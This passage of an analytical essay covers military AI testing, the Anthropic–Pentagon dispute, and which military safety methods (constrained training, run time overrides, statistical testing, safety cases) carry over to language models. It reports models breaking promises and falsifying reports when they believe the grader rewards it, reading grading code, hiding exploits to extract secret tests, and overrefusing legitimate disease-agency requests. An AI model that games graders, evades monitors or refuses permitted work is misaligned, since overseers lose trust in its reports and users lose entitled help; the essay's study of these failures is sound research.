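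Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department lacks this capacity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the independent operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The department's Responsible AI Office began building clearer test procedures this spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. NSPM-11 calls for assurance and standard test methods, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it doesn't name an office to provide the assurance or direct funding for it.

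Security approval to run a system on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model several times. Kane and Chaudhry propose granting approval provisionally and monitoring the system afterwards, while keeping a separate test of whether it does its job. Keeping that test separate seems sensible, because a model can be secure against hackers and still misidentify a school.

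In *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), the Pentagon's first AI chief proposes having specially qualified testers in each unit do some of the software testing, because sending every update to a central facility would take too long in wartime. These testers would see the conditions in which the software is used, but they would also report to commanders who want it to work.

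### What speed buys

Hegseth argues that delay is itself dangerous. In remarks carried by Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said barriers to testing and data sharing are "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". If an adversary fields better systems first, American troops are in more danger. A slow approval process can also leave them using an old model that makes more mistakes than its replacement.

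The war provides some evidence for this view. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said AI had cut the time needed to send threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, presents this as a benefit separate from faster targeting. After Minab, Central Command also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. A program that compared old records with new satellite images might have detected the playground.

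Critics reply that operators who handle more targets per hour can end up giving less thought to each one. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each package of intelligence, and that one design flaw can have outsized effects when the same software is used for so many decisions. Israel's Lavender system is the most cited example. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, that officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person. At that error rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account.

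Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, argues that such harm often begins with a false assumption that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures will repeat the error faster. He told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. AI can also introduce false assumptions. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that the human author of an intelligence analysis relied on false claims from an AI model.

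Both sides have a point, but about different tasks. It makes sense to send warnings within seconds, because a false one may only send an aircrew on a detour. Striking a false target can kill 156 people, and an analyst has time to check a new photograph of a school that has stood in the same place for years. The case for speed is weakest for fixed buildings, like the one the missile hit in Minab.

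### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June, a little over three months after the strike. The draft would require human supervision and records of how systems select targets. It would also write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive the review. The operational test office would be responsible for confirming that systems meet testing standards much like the directive's.

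The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, according to the Arms Control Association, so it is not hostile to autonomous weapons. It forbids using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Its repository of failures and near misses could eventually supply some of the missing evidence if units report their mistakes and someone also counts the uses that went well.

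In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. There is no public sign that the bill had become law by early December, and passing it would not guarantee quick results. The previous year's defence act authorised a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to oversee it, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the department had missed the deadlines for all three.

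## Which parts carry over to civilian alignment

Maven contains a language model, and language models are also the main subject of civilian alignment research. But most of the military methods come from work on much simpler systems, such as a docking spacecraft, which has a position, a velocity and a few thrusters. A language model reads and writes text on any subject, and an *agent* is a language model that can also use tools, for example to run programs or edit files. Civilian developers might still be able to use four parts of the military work: constrained training, an external override, statistical testing against a stated violation rate, and structured assurance arguments. Each rests on assumptions that are reasonable for a spacecraft but may fail for a language model.

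### A price on harmful answers

Constrained training relies on the cost signal measuring the harm the designers care about. A simulator can measure exactly how long a drone spends within radar range, but there is no direct measure of whether a language model's answer is harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a neural network to estimate how harmful an answer is.

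Dai and colleagues at Peking University asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, rather than asking which of two answers they preferred overall. Paid workers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. $C$ is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

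The original goal was a cost of zero or less for every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning can't easily ensure that, so the team limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(y,x)] + d \le 0,$$

where $d$ is a margin that the designer chooses. They then solved this with the same Lagrangian price on violations that the drone and air strike studies used.

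Limiting the average is a weaker safeguard here than it is for aircraft, because this cost can be negative. With $d = 0$, a model would meet the limit exactly if it gave a harmful answer scoring +9 to one prompt in ten and harmless answers scoring −1 to the other nine. A count of violations never goes below zero, so a very safe flight can't cancel out the violations on a dangerous one.

The method still worked well in practice. Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds, attacking it with new prompts before the second and third. The share of answers that workers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and the answers also became more helpful. The team also tested seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties sacrificed either harmlessness or helpfulness, much as fixed radar penalties forced a trade-off for the Chinese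 drones, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

The weak point is the measurement of harm. Workers agreed with each other about safety only 67 per cent of the time, and the final cost model classified 86 per cent of test answers correctly. An altimeter with about one wrong reading in seven would be useless for enforcing an altitude floor. Constrained training therefore carries over as a good way to trade helpfulness against estimated harm, but it doesn't limit actual harm.

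Civilian developers may also not have needed the military work. Dai and colleagues take the constrained decision process from a textbook by Eitan Altman and their objective from a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and others, so the two fields may both draw on older mathematics.

### What the successors changed

Later versions address several of these problems. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. Its rule for updating the price is

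$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit and $\alpha$ sets the speed. Because the rule changes the logarithm, the price always stays positive, and the model can never earn credit for causing harm. But a low price recovers slowly. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the cost is 2 above the limit, a price of 1 rises by 22 per cent in one update, and a price of 0.01 rises by only 0.2 per cent. A model that started to misbehave late in training, after a long period of compliance, might meet little resistance for a while.

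*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. This avoids a penalty weight that adjusts too slowly or overshoots, but researchers must again decide how large the penalty should be.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three other successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a requirement that the model be safe with high statistical confidence, which is similar to the 59 clean trials. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which should make it harder for many mild answers to offset a terrible one. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model produces its answer. That makes it more like a filter than a training method, though it still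 relies on a learned estimate of harm.

Dai and colleagues limited their work to single exchanges. Their model is like the Turkish air strike planner in this respect, which makes one decision before take-off. An agent, by contrast, may take hundreds of steps that are each harmless alone but lead to a harmful result.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A flight controller has no model of its grader. FFI's wingman, for example, receives four numbers about its position and course, none of which indicates that a reward exists. A language model, however, has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and may infer that an automatic grader will score its answer.

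In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how *reward-seeking* models are, meaning how much their behaviour depends on what they believe the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and style guides and trained two copies of each model on different sets of them. In one set, for example, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. The other set reversed the preferences. If the copies' behaviour changed with the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader. Stating the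 preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

They applied this to four stages of a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model from later stages favored the grader more when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

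In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

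In both columns, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership and the grader opposite preferences. The early model's odds of breaking its promise were about twice as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. The late model's odds were about 68 times as high. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

These results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the released o3 did have safety training. The effect also varies between models. Training that taught the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Still, the o3 result is direct evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen this tendency as a side effect.

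Reward-seeking is a particular problem for constrained training because a cost model is one more grader. A reward-seeker would learn to avoid whatever the cost model detects, and a better way of setting the penalty's weight would not change that. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader receives full reward, so training has nothing to penalise.

### Overrides for agents

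Run time assurance should work better with such a model, since its guarantee doesn't depend on why the network issued a command. The method needs a limit that software can check, a safe backup, and a controller that can act only through the filter.

Some of an agent's actions meet the first condition easily. In the promise experiment, a program that blocked every call to the editing tool would have prevented every violation, whatever the model believed about its grader. Developers can also set limits about as clear as an altitude floor, such as preventing an agent from deleting certain files, spending above a set amount or connecting to the internet.

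The regulatory report is different because a filter would need the true figures to detect false ones, and if it had them, nobody would need the model to write the report. Checking every possible case is also infeasible. A grid for a ten-variable drone needs $10^{20}$ cells, and there are $10^{5000}$ possible 1,000-word prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 words. The filter for general text therefore has to be another learned model that estimates harm, which cannot provide the same guarantee.

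A safe backup is also hard to find, because even refusing to answer can cause problems. In 2025, a commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial model has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that records risk scores but, like the alerts in the targeting software before the Minab strike, has no authority to intervene. Anthropic can't see the scores.

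An agent might also be able to get around the filter. A docking network produces thruster commands and has no access to the override's code, but an agent might have access to the computer that runs its monitor. Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 versions searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. An override for an agent therefore has to run where the agent can't read or change it, a computer security problem that the spacecraft engineers didn't have to solve.

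The docking experiments did address one difficulty, since switching the override off showed which networks depended on it. Someone running the same test on a language model would also have to make sure that nothing in the model's surroundings revealed whether the override was on.

### Testing something that may recognise the test

Statistical testing is in some ways much easier for language models than for jets. The 30 million failure-free trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in ten million are conceivable with short prompts. The bottleneck is judging the answers. If an automatic judge wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless answers, people would have to check 300,000 false alarms.

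The calculation also requires a system that stays fixed. According to Anthropic's evidence in the court record, which the government did not rebut, a deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, and a new version replaces the old one completely. A tester can therefore be sure which model the results describe, but has to start again with each version. Agents that store notes between tasks are harder to test, because their behaviour can change even though their weights don't.

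The assumption that the trials resemble real use is the most likely to fail. Dai and colleagues' figure of 2.45 per cent applies to one set of prompts, including some that the researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers. The rate might be lower for ordinary users and could be much higher for a determined attacker who had found a weakness.

Testing has a deeper problem when a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Suppose a tester ran 300 promise experiments on the late o3 version that believed the grader rewarded honesty, and saw 27 violations. By the usual calculation, the true rate is below 13 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the copy with the opposite belief broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. More trials would narrow the estimate without revealing this, because they would all test the model under the same belief. *An alignment assessment of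 recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, found that the company's models had also made the reverse mistake of discounting evidence that their test surroundings were real.

A tester only has to reproduce a flight controller's inputs, because the wingman will respond the same way to the same four numbers in a test and in service. Testing a language model requires varying what the model believes about the test, as Højmark and colleagues did. A stated violation rate is therefore useful for harms that don't depend on whether the model believes it is being watched, such as unintentional factual errors, and much less useful for deception.

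### Assurance arguments

An assurance case links each safety claim to evidence. This format carries over easily because it requires few assumptions about the system. Civilian researchers usually call it a *safety case*. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make: the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it.

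The argument from inability needs only capability tests, but it gets weaker as models improve. The argument from control is a form of run time assurance and has the same strengths and gaps. The argument from trustworthiness usually relies on good behaviour in tests, and the o3 results undermine that step.

Writing the argument down is still useful because the developer then has to state, and give evidence for, the claim that the model behaves in service as it does in tests. Højmark and colleagues' method could supply some of that evidence. They checked it on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. In most cases it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please, but it had trouble with the model that favoured users. These results are promising for a new method, but it is too unreliable to support a safety case alone.

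DARPA's continual assurance is harder to transfer to language models. An aircraft can slow down when its camera images become unfamiliar, but people use language models because these models can handle unfamiliar requests. A monitor that stopped the model at every unfamiliar input would make it useless.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious case for transfer comes from a research programme called *guaranteed safe AI*. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with a proof of safety or at least a bound on risk. This requires a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The vehicle approaching a wall is a small example. Its equations of motion are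 the world model, $h \ge 0$ is the specification, and a few lines of algebra are the verifier. One of the paper's co-authors, Sanjit Seshia, also worked on the military-funded TaxiNet study. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a civilian body, began funding research along these lines in 2024.

Formal verification is attractive for civilian alignment because nobody has to know the AI's goals. An untrusted model could design a controller for an electricity grid, and engineers would install it only if a separate program had checked a proof that it met its specification. A reward-seeking model would gain nothing by fooling a human grader. The specification might only have to rule out blackouts and damaged equipment, rather than describe everything people value.

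The main objection is that human values are not a known safe set. The formula for the vehicle works because everyone agrees on what a collision is and a sensor can measure the distance to the wall. Nobody has a similar formula for whether an action respects a person's interests. Dai and colleagues' workers disagreed about safety a third of the time, even though they had written guidelines and only had to judge single answers. Even a correct specification needs a world model that includes every way the system could cause harm. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that such models don't exist for complicated physical systems like the human body.

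Supporters can reply that a partial specification is better than none, and it is, as long as people remember what it leaves out, such as the civilians in the Turkish air strike study. A more capable system can find more ways to score well at the expense of something the specification omits.

The objection therefore seems decisive against treating alignment as one large safe-set problem, but it seems weak against proofs for narrow tasks. A proof that an agent can't send money without approval would be valuable even if nobody could define a good life. Better automated theorem proving will make the verifier more practical, but it won't provide the specification.

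### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In all four methods, someone has to set the limits from outside the mathematics. The equation for constrained training, for example, includes a budget $d$ but doesn't specify who may change it. Who may change such limits became the subject of a lawsuit in 2026, because limits that Anthropic regarded as safety measures were an obstacle to its military customer.

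The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war in Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

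Anthropic's argument about weapons mostly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer would likewise state a speed limit for a jet it had tested only up to that speed, and Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon works as anticipated. The argument about surveillance had less to do with engineering. Anthropic said that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to act lawfully was not enough.

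The Pentagon held that commanders decide, within the law, how to use their tools. An air force, for example, can exceed a manufacturer's speed limit in an emergency without asking. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael also warned in his risk memo that Anthropic might disable the model or alter its behaviour during an operation. Thayer (2026) argues more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

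The record favours Anthropic on the question of an off-switch. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. NSPM-11's later supplier clause targets a supplier's ability to disable a system, so it would not have applied to Claude Gov as Lin describes it.

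A stronger version of the Pentagon's worry, though, is that a supplier that disapproved of an operation could withhold its next model. Because each new model replaces the last, this would hurt a military that had come to depend on the model. A model can also refuse a request without its maker telling it to, as the disease control agency discovered. Testing before deployment should catch many such refusals, but probably not all.

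Both sides cited AI's unpredictability. Anthropic gave it as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons. At a hearing in May, two appeals judges in Washington suggested that unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the vendor, was enough to justify the supply-risk designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Unpredictability may be a good reason for a military to choose its suppliers carefully, but it is also a reason to doubt that the same technology is ready to select and attack targets.

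The courts have split, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August, Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and blocked the wider bans on federal agencies and contractors. She noted that the department remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail. In run time assurance terms, he was saying that stopping is not always a safe backup. That is correct for an aircraft in flight and for some military software, but it doesn't follow that a model with fewer limits is safer for the people it might be used against.

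Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts. A rehearing could change that, but it would not settle whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, because neither side has published test results that would show it.

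## Funding records, joint papers and the dual-use label

Safe RLHF and the Chinese air force academy's radar-avoiding drones use the same published mathematics, so a shared method doesn't show that civilian and military researchers worked together. Records of grants, contracts and co-authorship are more specific evidence because they show which military funders and civilian researchers worked on the same project.

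### Pentagon grants and Chinese co-authors

The most influential count is *Fox in the Henhouse*, published in September 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. AP's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* attributes the report to the committee's Republican members. Investigators searched publication databases for papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved a Chinese institution. They found about 1,400, linked to more than 300 grants. They then researched the institutions and co-authors, mostly in Chinese-language sources. Just over half of the papers, more than 700, involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

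That broad category includes the military, the intelligence services, state-owned arms companies, laboratories with a defence designation, and 14 universities with ties to the arms industry, seven of them known as the "Seven Sons". It also includes every university that China's defence-industry agency helps to run, such as Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

Most of the papers have nothing to do with AI, and many of the committee's examples concern alloys, semiconductors or explosives. One example that does involve AI is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang (one of the Seven Sons) and two American universities. The US Navy supported it with a grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems". NASA also contributed, and the committee thinks NASA's contribution may have broken a law that restricts the agency's dealings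 with China. Another example is a 2023 paper on coordinating robot swarms, which a Navy office funded and a Beihang researcher co-wrote.

Markov decision processes are the standard starting point for reinforcement learning of any kind. They do have direct uses in autonomous systems, electronic warfare and cyber defence, as the committee argues, but by the same reasoning Safe RLHF has direct military uses too. The title of the Navy grant is better evidence of a military purpose than the mathematics is, though it shows only what the Navy wanted.

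### What a shared by-line shows

Co-authorship is weak evidence of how much anyone learned from a project. A Chinese co-author might have designed the experiment or just supplied a sample. The committee classifies papers largely by institution, so its list can include papers with only a remote link to the military. For example, it lists a hydrogen production paper by researchers at MIT and Peking University because they used supercomputers that a Chinese military university had developed.

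Timing is another problem. The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges in a footnote that many of the grants began before the period it studied and that peer review takes time. A paper from 2023 can describe work that finished years earlier, and an author may have joined the listed employer after the work was done.

The committee's figures also vary. Its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), puts the number of defence-linked papers at about 800 and the funding at more than $2.5 billion. That is a large sum for so many papers, so it probably includes the full value of grants that mostly paid for other work. In July 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, gave the same report's total as about 2,400 papers. *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (2026) doesn't explain the increase.

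These totals don't measure how common such collaboration is. If Pentagon grants produced 10,000 papers in those two years, 700 would be 7 per cent of them, but 1.4 per cent if the grants produced 50,000.

The committee has stronger evidence for a few cases. According to a document it obtained, attributed to the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a 12-year partnership with an American professor helped China develop materials for advanced weapons. Such a statement from the recipient is much better evidence of a transfer than a joint by-line, but it concerns materials science. The committee's examples on decision processes and swarms rest on affiliations, grant titles and possible applications.

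### The Chinese military's suppliers

McFaul and colleagues studied the overlap through the PLA's public award notices. They used keyword searches and language models to pick out the AI-related contracts, then researched each of the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three quarters were firms that declare no state ownership. Two thirds of these firms were founded after 2010, and many advertise products for both civilian and military customers.

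The contracts were mostly small. The 2,090 notices that list a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Established defence suppliers still dominated, with state-owned firms and defence-linked research institutions taking 11 of the top 15 places. But some universities without well-documented military ties also won contracts for products with clear military uses.

There were 1,039 purchase notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20 per cent, although the study reports 16 per cent.

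These findings show a weakness in judging research by institution. A list of defence universities covers plenty of harmless work and misses civilian universities and young companies that sell to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the private firms and research institutions in their data face no US sanctions. They recommend a more evidence-based approach that would also let harmless collaborations continue.

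### What the Pentagon now forbids

Much of the work that the House committee criticised was allowed at the time, and the committee objected to that too. Since October 2025, the Pentagon has not been allowed to fund fundamental research in collaboration with any institution on its "1286 list", named after a section of a 2018 defence law. The Department of War's *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) extends the ban to 12 other government lists.

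The matrix treats past co-authorship more cautiously than the committee does. If a researcher has published in the past five years with someone at a listed institution, the funder must require steps to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that reason alone.

The 1286 list has grown to 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to Kharon, a sanctions research firm. In July 2026 the Pentagon added three civilian universities: Shanghai Jiao Tong, Fudan and Shandong. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of politicising scientific cooperation.

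The current list, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, includes the universities behind three of the Chinese drone studies: Air Force Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University and Shenyang Ligong University. It does not include Tsinghua University or Peking University, where Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF. It does include Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans about military AI. The ban covers only research funding, but a university worried about its grants may avoid such talks too.

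In August the Department of War ordered 30 American institutions to review their foreign ties and end problematic partnerships, or risk losing research funding. They included MIT, according to an official quoted in *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. By 19 October the audits had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the CCP. The statement doesn't give the collaborations' topics, so the effect on AI safety research is unknown.

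### Counting a country's safety research

Comparisons of national effort on AI safety depend on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted English-language AI safety articles published between 2019 and 2024. It found 11,829 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one, or 21 and 12 per cent of the world total. China's annual output grew by 365 per cent over the period, and America's by 66 per cent.

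ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. CSET staff labelled a set of articles by this definition, and a classifier built using those labels sorted the rest. The definition covers robustness, testing, monitoring and control. It doesn't exclude military work, and it lets whoever builds or deploys a system decide what the system is for and which side effects are unwanted. A drone that avoids radar and destroys its target is doing what its makers intended, so a paper on making it do so reliably could count as AI safety research.

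No published study appears to have measured how much such papers affect the national totals. As a small illustration, eight of the ten simulation studies compared earlier seem to fit ETO's definition. The exceptions are the Norwegian wingman study and the Chinese dogfighting study, which are about performance. ETO counts a paper once for each country with an author on it, so the Turkish air strike study, which has an author at Stanford, also counts for the United States.

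| Studies counted | China | United States | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight that fit the definition | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Without tasks that involve an opponent | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Without confirmed military connections | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Leaving out combat tasks removes all the Chinese studies and one of the five American ones. Leaving out studies with a confirmed military connection removes three American studies and one Chinese one, which leaves two from each country. How an analyst defines "military" can therefore change the comparison as much as the decision to exclude military work. These studies are not a representative sample, so they can't show how much the definition would change the full totals. ETO's classifier might also have sorted some of them differently.

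The United States' lead over China in the full totals is fairly secure, because it would have to lose 43 per cent of its articles, and China none, before the totals were equal. The ratio, now about 1.7 to 1, is less secure. If 20 per cent of the Chinese articles and 5 per cent of the American ones were military and an analyst removed them, it would rise to 2.1 to 1.

Changes in the underlying data may matter more than either choice. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with American authors on 30 per cent of them, or about 13,500. The newer count for 2019 to 2024 is lower, even though American output was growing, so changes in the data or method must explain most of the drop. The counts also omit papers published only in Chinese, so they could miss both civilian and military work.

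ETO's *Documentation* describes public labels for individual papers, so a researcher could run a better test by matching the papers labelled as AI safety against funding acknowledgements and military affiliations, then recounting. A narrower definition would also help. CSET has treated robustness, interpretability and reward learning as three areas highly relevant to AI safety. Few of the eight studies would clearly belong in any of them, because most are about keeping a vehicle within stated limits.

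### Free to publish, forbidden to share

"Dual-use" means having both civilian and military applications, as most work on learning systems does. The House committee calls all Pentagon-funded projects "potentially dual-use". This label is too broad to help decide which projects need protection, so the law relies on other distinctions.

American export rules require licences for some dual-use items, depending on the item, destination and buyer. They generally exempt technology and software that result from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish. A 1985 presidential directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The Pentagon's 2026 matrix still uses that definition.

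Suppose an American university team designs an override for a small drone. The team can publish its equations and code, which engineers at Beihang could then read. But under the Pentagon's funding rules, the team could not use a Pentagon grant to develop the equations with a colleague at Beihang. A finished control unit, or a version tuned with unpublished data about a military drone, might need an export licence.

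These rules therefore restrict collaboration much more than they restrict the spread of published methods. Restricting collaboration can still matter, because co-authors share failed attempts, unfinished code and practical advice that never reach the paper. A paper with a short proof about a barrier function may contain nearly everything a competent engineer needs, but a paper on training a policy that works on a real aircraft probably doesn't.

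China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to accessing them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

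The American exemption covers work that researchers intend to publish, whereas the Chinese one, as AsiaOne describes it, covers work that is already public. A Chinese researcher might therefore need permission to send unpublished code to a foreign co-author if the code fell under a listed technology. Both exemptions would allow the published papers on constrained training and control barrier functions to circulate freely.

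### Whether safer weapons get used more

Sharing safety methods freely is harmless only if the methods are harmless. Commanders prefer weapons they trust, and some militaries require evidence of safety before they approve a weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons can't enter service until senior officials have reviewed the test results. A method that helps a weapon pass that review also helps put it into service. Ukraine's security service reportedly stopped using Altius drones because they crashed and missed their targets, so fixing those faults would presumably have kept the drones in use.

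The reply is that accidents hurt everyone. An uncrewed aircraft that strays over a border could look like the start of an attack, and both countries benefit from preventing that. Armed forces may also field unreliable weapons whether or not safety research improves them, in which case the research reduces accidents without adding weapons. The Pentagon has been speeding up deployment while cutting its test office, which suggests that a lack of trust isn't always what keeps weapons from being deployed.

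A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let $p$ be the chance that one use of a weapon causes an accident, and $N$ the number of uses. The expected number of accidents is $Np$. Suppose that use increases as the weapon becomes safer, according to

$$N = k\,p^{-\varepsilon}, \quad\text{so that}\quad Np = k\,p^{\,1-\varepsilon},$$

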